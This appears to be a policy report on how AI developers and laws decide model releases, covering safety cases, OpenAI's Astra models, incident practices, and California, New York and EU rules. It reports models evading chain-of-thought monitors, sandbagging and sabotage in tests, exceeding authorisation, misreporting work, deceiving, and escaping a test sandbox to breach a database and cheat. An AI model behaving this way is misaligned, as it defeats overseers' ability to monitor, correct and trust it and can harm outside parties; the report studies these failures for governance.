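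Much of this criticism applies to any evidence gathered before a launch. Larch's 200 tests can't rule out an unknown trick either, and a safety case at least has a place to state the assumption that no such trick exists. The objection about false confidence is stronger, because the format encourages writers to start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect support for it.

Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of an AI system causing a catastrophe stays below a set threshold for as long as it is deployed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have so far used them for partial or specific risks. A claim about one danger and one group of users is much easier to check, so the critics' argument is weaker against it. The method probably cannot yet support a broad claim that a general-purpose model will cause no catastrophe.

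### Three release decisions

In 2026 Anthropic restricted one model, and OpenAI released one model and withheld another. The table separates what the companies had written in advance from what people had to add.

| Decision | Written criterion | Judgement added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted in April | Anthropic's policy at the time had no pass-or-fail test for release | Whether to restrict the model, and who should have it |
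| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether the test results, monitoring and access limits were sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September | OpenAI's framework has no threshold for exceeding authorisation or misreporting work | How much of either behaviour was too much |

Anthropic decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview about two months after it dropped its commitment to pause. Its new policy contained no pass-or-fail limit for models, so the restriction was probably a matter of judgement. A company can evidently be cautious without a release criterion, but an outsider reading the policy in March could not have predicted the decision.

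Restricted access has since become fairly common for models with strong cyber abilities. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists Anthropic's Glasswing programme, OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's access scheme for vetted defenders. The analyst firm concludes that developers deliberately keep the best abilities businesses can buy off the shelf a step behind what the developers know their models can do.

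OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, when it only suspected that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. One of the two routes to a Critical rating requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the examples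 OpenAI described cover only a few, so OpenAI still had to use some judgement, and it applied the stricter rating.

It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards were sufficient. On tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI's separate classifiers and account monitoring should lower that figure considerably, but in its announcement the company did not give a combined failure rate or say what rate would have been too high.

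OpenAI also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. It gave Astra very difficult tasks and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training, and to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

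OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their **chain of thought**, the reasoning they write before they act. But Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. It reasoned in part that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

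This reasoning resembles the method of accepting a higher risk in one place in exchange for a lower one elsewhere, but the two findings may not be independent. If some of the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Results that depend only on actions, such as those from the decoy tests, are therefore stronger evidence of improvement than the number of flags.

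On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient, while its red team was still carrying out a new wave of attacks. By the release two days later, it reported that it had carried out new rounds of this testing. A written criterion would have stated beforehand which test results would stop the launch.

OpenAI considered how its safeguards would affect users but did not quantify the effect. It expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defensive security work, more than it ultimately wanted, and accepted this at launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders later.

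**GPT-6.1 Astra** was better than the previous model at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it would continue without asking permission and sometimes turn to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

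These faults are related to OpenAI's efforts to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before completing a task. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there because the user or the company doesn't want the agent to go further. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

OpenAI withheld the model even though its published thresholds did not require it to. The comparison with the predecessor suggests a criterion OpenAI could write down: a new model must not exceed its authorisation, or misreport its work, more often than the model it replaces. A reviewer could check this by comparing the two models' test results. The rule would not guarantee that the older model was safe enough, and a developer would still have to decide how large a difference could be due to chance.

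### Changes after the launch

A model can become riskier after release without any change to its weights. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more opportunities to make a damaging mistake than one that only responds to requests, and a person is less likely to be watching it. Test results for Astra are therefore only partial evidence about dots.

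The card's other amendments concerned the evidence. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because staff had configured the test wrongly. The same day it published Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment evaluations. Neither change necessarily called the release into question. A reviewer can use such a change log to check whether the company reconsidered a decision when the evidence behind it changed, but only if the original record specified which results the decision depended on.

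Developers can list in advance the changes that would reopen a decision on internal use or release. Access to new tools, a longer running time, weaker filters and a wider group of users are obvious candidates. The possible outcomes should also include suspension, as the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed.

### Harm before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The models cheated on the test by escaping from the company's isolated environment and breaking into a Hugging Face database that held the answers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI had disclosed another case a day earlier. An unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and published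 them.

The public had no access to the versions involved in either case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a non-profit that writes standards for controlling AI, compared the Hugging Face breach to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards from its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If this is right, OpenAI already had the necessary safeguards but was not running them at the time. Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off during a capability test, since otherwise they would measure the filters instead of the model. But the test environment then has to provide all the protection. A criterion that applies only to the version on sale, however strict, cannot address the risk during testing.

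A model can also endanger people outside the company without escaping. An employee with access to an unrestricted version could misuse it, or a thief could steal it. Transformer also describes a less visible danger, in which a model that writes its developer's research code alters experiments or hides inconvenient results. That could weaken the tests that later release decisions depend on.

After the breach, OpenAI paused any work in its research systems that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which workloads could resume. On 20 September, a model in training still got past the new network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

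OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order itself can take much longer to arrive. In August, the company aimed for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the staff's own 30 minutes began only after that alert. Unless OpenAI has shortened those steps, a model could keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

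### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers write safety documents before continuing frontier training runs. It conceded in the proposal that full safety cases would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of AI capability.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, sets out the procedure.

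1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and the head or a vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
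4. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, may have invalidated the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. The company's oversight committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

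The required dissent sensibly addresses the worry that people who write a safety case argue towards the conclusion they want. The vetoes improve on a majority vote because one worried executive can stop a run. But all the reviewers named are senior people at a company that benefits from faster progress, and a veto works only if somebody is willing to use it. The automatic pause in step 4 is closer to a criterion because it depends on a clock, and an auditor could check from the records whether it worked.

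The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work. The article gives no figures for those levels, and notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The July breach happened during an evaluation, so a safety case written only for a training run might have missed it.

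### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write AI because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order requires the term in official communications.

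The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. Near-misses are counted separately. The table follows the account in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Give agents the least access they need; assess risks before work starts |
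| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Set each agent's boundaries; keep agents away from monitoring logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity. | Keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before work resumes. | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
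| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Share timelines with victims; report near-misses voluntarily |

Much of this responds to the summer's incidents. Operators should design their controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls before use, and bring in outside auditors.

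The definition of a control incident leaves out cases where an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. The distinction helps investigators separate a model's own behaviour from an attacker's, but the victim suffers the same damage either way. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, raises this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and argues that the guidance neglects the organisations affected. According to the article, about half of the incidents that came to light between July and October reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Hugging Face breach illustrates the complaint.

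NIST plans further guidance. According to MeriTalk, the agency's road map includes an update to its main incident-response document and possibly a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, but sets no deadlines.

The most important recommendation for decisions, listed under preparation, is that an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This adds a go/no-go decision at points where release criteria rarely apply, and makes senior leaders answerable for the result.

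However, "satisfied" leaves most of the decision open, because the guidance does not specify how much risk leaders may accept, what evidence they need or who can challenge them. One assessment can cover several runs, but somebody has to judge when a new run differs enough to need its own. Two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions, as Larch and Hazel did under NIST's framework.

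The practice on recovery is considerably more demanding. Before restarting after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the residual risk it accepts. Most of these checks can fail regardless of how leaders feel about the risk. The rule on starting work sets no comparable test for an organisation that has never had an incident.

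A developer could close some of that gap by defining "satisfied" itself. Larch might decide that no test with safeguards off can begin until three conditions hold: an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to break out of the test network, staff have stopped every agent within one minute in a drill, and two named executives have signed a statement of the remaining risk. The first two are tests that Larch could fail, and the third records who accepted the remaining risk. Larch would still have to justify choosing two weeks and one minute, but the conditions would be specific enough for auditors to check and critics to dispute.

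## What state and European laws require of a launch

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act govern the release of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three require developers to manage severe risks, but none specifies how safe a model must be before release. They differ mainly in whether a developer must keep to a risk limit it has set for itself, and whether a public authority can object that the limit is too lax.

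The EU also has a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed release procedure than any of the three laws.

### Four questions about each law

| | Must the developer have a process? | Must it set a criterion? | Must it obey its own criterion? | May the state reject the criterion? |
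|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | In part: thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no pass mark for safeguards | Yes | No express power |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Yes | In part, as in California | Yes | No express power |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly | In effect, by demanding measures against the risk |
| Code of Practice (EU, voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In effect, through the AI Act |

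The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. The New York State Legislature adopted the same ten subjects. In the EU, according to INNOQ's *Obligations for Providers of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols", including by attacking them to find faults. They must also mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack.

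The state laws only partly require a release criterion. A developer's framework must describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A framework that set a capability threshold and promised that executives would "consider whether safeguards are adequate" would probably satisfy California's SB 53. New York's wording is slightly stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The EU AI Act lets the provider decide when it has mitigated a risk enough, but signatories of the Code of Practice must set acceptance criteria.

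The most important change SB 53 made was to legally require companies to follow their own frameworks. Compliance was previously voluntary, but the state can now penalise a company that fails to comply.

Neither California nor New York clearly authorizes an official to reject a lax limit. California's attorney general can sue a company whose framework omits a required subject, or one that doesn't follow its framework. Hazel AI, the invented company that accepts ten times as many break-ins as its rival Larch, would comply if it published its limit and kept to it. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act, possibly including further reporting requirements. This power probably does not extend to setting the limits themselves.

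The European Commission has more power. It can evaluate a model, and under Article 93 of the AI Act it can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Signing the Code doesn't prevent this, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore challenge Hazel's limit, but it would have to argue that the model is dangerous, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure that Hazel exceeded.

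### Scope and penalties

| | Developers covered | Harms covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Full duties for developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
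| AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The European duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's power to fine providers began a year later.

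For a large company, the maximum penalty is much higher under European law than under SB 53. If Larch had revenue of $20 billion a year, the European maximum would be $600 million, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. Late amendments to SB 53 cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A company could commit several violations in one launch, but even ten would cost Larch at most $10 million. Larch would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fines.

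Companies below the revenue threshold have lighter duties in both states. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions.

The state laws also define catastrophic risk more narrowly than the table suggests. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model escaping the control of its developer or user, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Larch's release criterion deals with people who use its model to break into networks, but an attack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however much the model helped. The EU Code covers such attacks because it requires every signatory to assess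 the risk of cyber offences.

### What the developer must do, and when

| Stage | California and New York | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish a framework; in New York, also file a disclosure statement | Assess the risks in full; approve a framework at least two weeks ahead and give it to the AI Office within five business days |
| At launch | Publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card | Give the AI Office a model report |
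| After launch | Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons; review the framework every year | Update the report if the case for accepting the risk weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

The transparency report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish it at launch, so nobody else has to see it beforehand. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

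A limited release counts as a launch in both states. If Larch gave its model to 40 security firms to look for flaws in their own networks, it would have to publish a transparency report. It would not need one if it gave the model to outsiders mainly to test it.

The framework must also cover internal use, which release criteria often neglect. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which in New York the new office must agree to. The summaries are confidential in both states, so outside critics can't use them.

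SB 53 is weaker on changes to a framework. Suppose Larch's published limit is 2 successes in 200 attempts, and its testers succeed 12 times. If Larch releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and therefore the law. But Larch could first raise its limit to 20, release the model and take up to 30 days to publish the new limit and the reasons for the change. A court might decide that the old limit applied until Larch published the new one, but the statute doesn't expressly settle this. Larch would have to avoid misleading the public in the meantime.

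New York's disclosure statement resembles a licence more closely than anything in SB 53 does. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. However, the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer can file one whether or not its model is safe.

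### How standards enter the law

California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't name any standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are obvious candidates, but following them creates no legal presumption that a developer's safeguards were adequate. A developer that has made little use of standards could perhaps comply by explaining its approach.

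California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet it would violate SB 53. Federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could therefore become binding on developers that choose it.

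The EU gives standards more legal weight. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist. Complying with the general NIST and ISO standards does not by itself create this presumption.

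Until a harmonised standard appears, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other means.

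A future harmonised standard might not supply the missing limit. The people writing standards for other parts of the AI Act were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk, and the writers of a standard on frontier models might well be reluctant to set one for a biological attack.

### The EU Code's test for acceptable risk

The Code's procedure applies before a model goes on the EU market, and again if the case for accepting its risks weakens materially.

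1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. It also searches for other systemic risks and writes scenarios for each one.
2. **Analyse them.** The signatory gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
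3. **Define tiers.** For each risk, the signatory sets levels based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. **Explain the test.** The signatory describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify this method.
5. **Add a safety margin.** The margin allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers manage to defeat.
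6. **Decide.** The signatory proceeds only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

(A signatory can use other criteria in step 3 if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks named in step 1.)

This is considerably more demanding than NIST's rule that residual risk should not exceed the developer's tolerance, because a signatory must also justify its tolerance, consider its risks together and leave room for error. The decision in step 6 also covers development and use, so a company cannot wait until launch to apply the test.

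The Code makes companies plan ahead by requiring a tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must outline the safeguards it would need for each tier and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have to outline the safeguards for a Critical level before any of its models reached that level.

The procedure is less precise about whether the safeguards are good enough. The tiers must be measurable, but they mainly describe the model's abilities. The Code does not require a measurable limit on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A signatory could set an exact threshold for a dangerous ability and then describe the remaining risk as "low", if it justified that description.

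Larch's pass mark of 2 in 200 equals the 1% success rate that it accepts, which leaves no safety margin for chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, Larch would need 299 independent attempts with no successes. The Code doesn't prescribe this calculation, but the AI Office could reasonably ask Larch why it had made no allowance for chance.

### What goes into the model report

The signatory uses the model report to show that it followed the procedure. The section on reasons for proceeding is the most useful for judging a launch. In it, the signatory justifies accepting the risks, describes its safety margins and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It also explains how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

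The report includes all test results relevant to the risks and explains how staff ran and scored each test. The company compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. For each relevant test, it supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. A company that chose its own samples could leave out embarrassing ones. If scoring is disputed, as it was when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, officials could read the samples to see what the model did.

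Signatories must attach any available reports from the outside evaluators they used, as far as confidentiality permits. A signatory that used none must explain why the Code allowed this.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

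The company provides the report by the time the model goes on the market, and officials don't have to approve it before launch. It can delay the full version by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. During the delay, officials have an interim report that gives the reasons for proceeding but may not include the full test results. Under the Code, the Commission therefore has good evidence for intervening after a release but little time to prevent one.

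The rule for later changes is stricter. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before making the change available. The Code lists access to additional tools as one example of a change that can do this. A reviewer would have had good reason to ask OpenAI for an updated report when it added always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra.

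CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". That seems right for documentation and justification, but it is less clear that the Code makes companies accept less risk, because each signatory still chooses its own criteria and is the first to judge whether it has met them.

### The release bans that California and New York dropped

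Both states came close to banning unsafe releases. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

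The ban would have applied regardless of what a developer's own policy allowed. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have been $100 million.

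"Unreasonable" is still a vague test, so a developer might not have known whether its model failed until a court decided, perhaps after the harm had occurred. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The last factor could have made a weak policy look acceptable if the whole industry had weak policies. The ban would also have covered only very large harms. The 50 break-ins a year that Hazel tolerates, at about $1 million each, would cost $50 million, a tenth of the $500 million figure.

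Another part of SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to readily establish whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent. A legislature could adopt this rule without a release ban, and it would make a developer's duty to follow its own framework much easier to enforce. SB 1047 also required yearly independent audits, which Illinois and California have since addressed in separate laws.

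*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the tech industry lobbied intensely against the bill and called it an innovation killer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

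Newsom did not single out the release ban, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The bill's supporters called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

A later analysis for the California State Assembly quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma governments face. Measures they take early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave them unprepared for a sudden leap in what AI can do.

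Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. So his objection to size thresholds can't fully explain why the new law dropped the ban. A plausible explanation is that a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure than in one that can stop a release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the new law as a blueprint for other states.

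New York followed it after first passing a stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) stated that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text omits that sentence.

| Subject | As first passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
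| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate ones | Developer must describe how it applies them, and comply with its framework |
| Test records | Enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion, from one incident |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
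| Court order to stop a violation | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the homeland security division | Attorney general and a new specialist office |

The amendments strengthened the law in a few ways, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic, adding summaries of internal risk, and creating an office with staff and rulemaking powers. But they made the law much weaker on the release decision.

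The bill's sponsors had argued that the danger was close, and a New York State Senate page supporting the bill cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

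Matching California's rule lets a developer write one framework for both states. That is a reason for New York to copy California, but it doesn't show that California's rule is the right one, because a common rule could have included a release ban.

### Enforcement and alleged breaches

These laws are hard to judge because there has been little enforcement so far. New York's act is not yet in force, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. No penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for these models appears to have become public by early December. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is not due until 2027 and will be anonymised.

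The best-known allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

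The framework's text gives the allegation some support, since it links safeguards against misbehaviour to a High rating in cybersecurity. But an ambiguous policy is hard to enforce, so SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks could discourage the precise commitments that make a framework useful. A developer that promises "at most 2 successes in 200 attempts" risks a penalty if it launches a model after recording 3, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" runs much less risk.

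A developer may also have more than one policy, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal purposes, and its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that both documents bind the company. OpenAI could reply that only the Frontier Governance Framework does. Until a court decides, a reviewer should ask a developer which document it regards as legally binding and compare the release criteria in that document with those in the developer's other policies.

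The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face might not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these in that case. The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so the breach could qualify only if the models' methods counted as deception. New York's original bill had a broader category, for a model that acts other than at a user's request and so provides evidence of greater danger, and would have given the developer 72 hours to report it. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

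## How the US government tests and restricts specific models

California and New York did not expressly give any official the power to stop a dangerous launch, but the federal government used export controls to restrict a specific model in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer their models for government testing.

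### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure.

1. Agencies build a classified benchmarking process to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold at which a model becomes a **covered frontier model**.
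2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days in step 3 back from the model's release to trusted partners, and the public could get the model later than those partners do. News reports often describe step 3 instead as 30 days before public release.

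Developers can decline to take part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a previous draft allowed the government 90 days, and an early unsigned one would have made the vetting mandatory. Under the signed text, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what agencies can do under this section, and another preserves their powers under other laws, including export controls.

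The threshold in step 1 is a capability threshold, not a release criterion. Officials may get to examine a model that crosses it, but the order sets no standard for the model's safeguards and no consequence if they are weak. The threshold also covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not cross it unless the model was also good at hacking.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while NIST has only a consulting role. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take it to also include the decision on each model. This reading is reasonable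 because the order names nobody else to make that decision.

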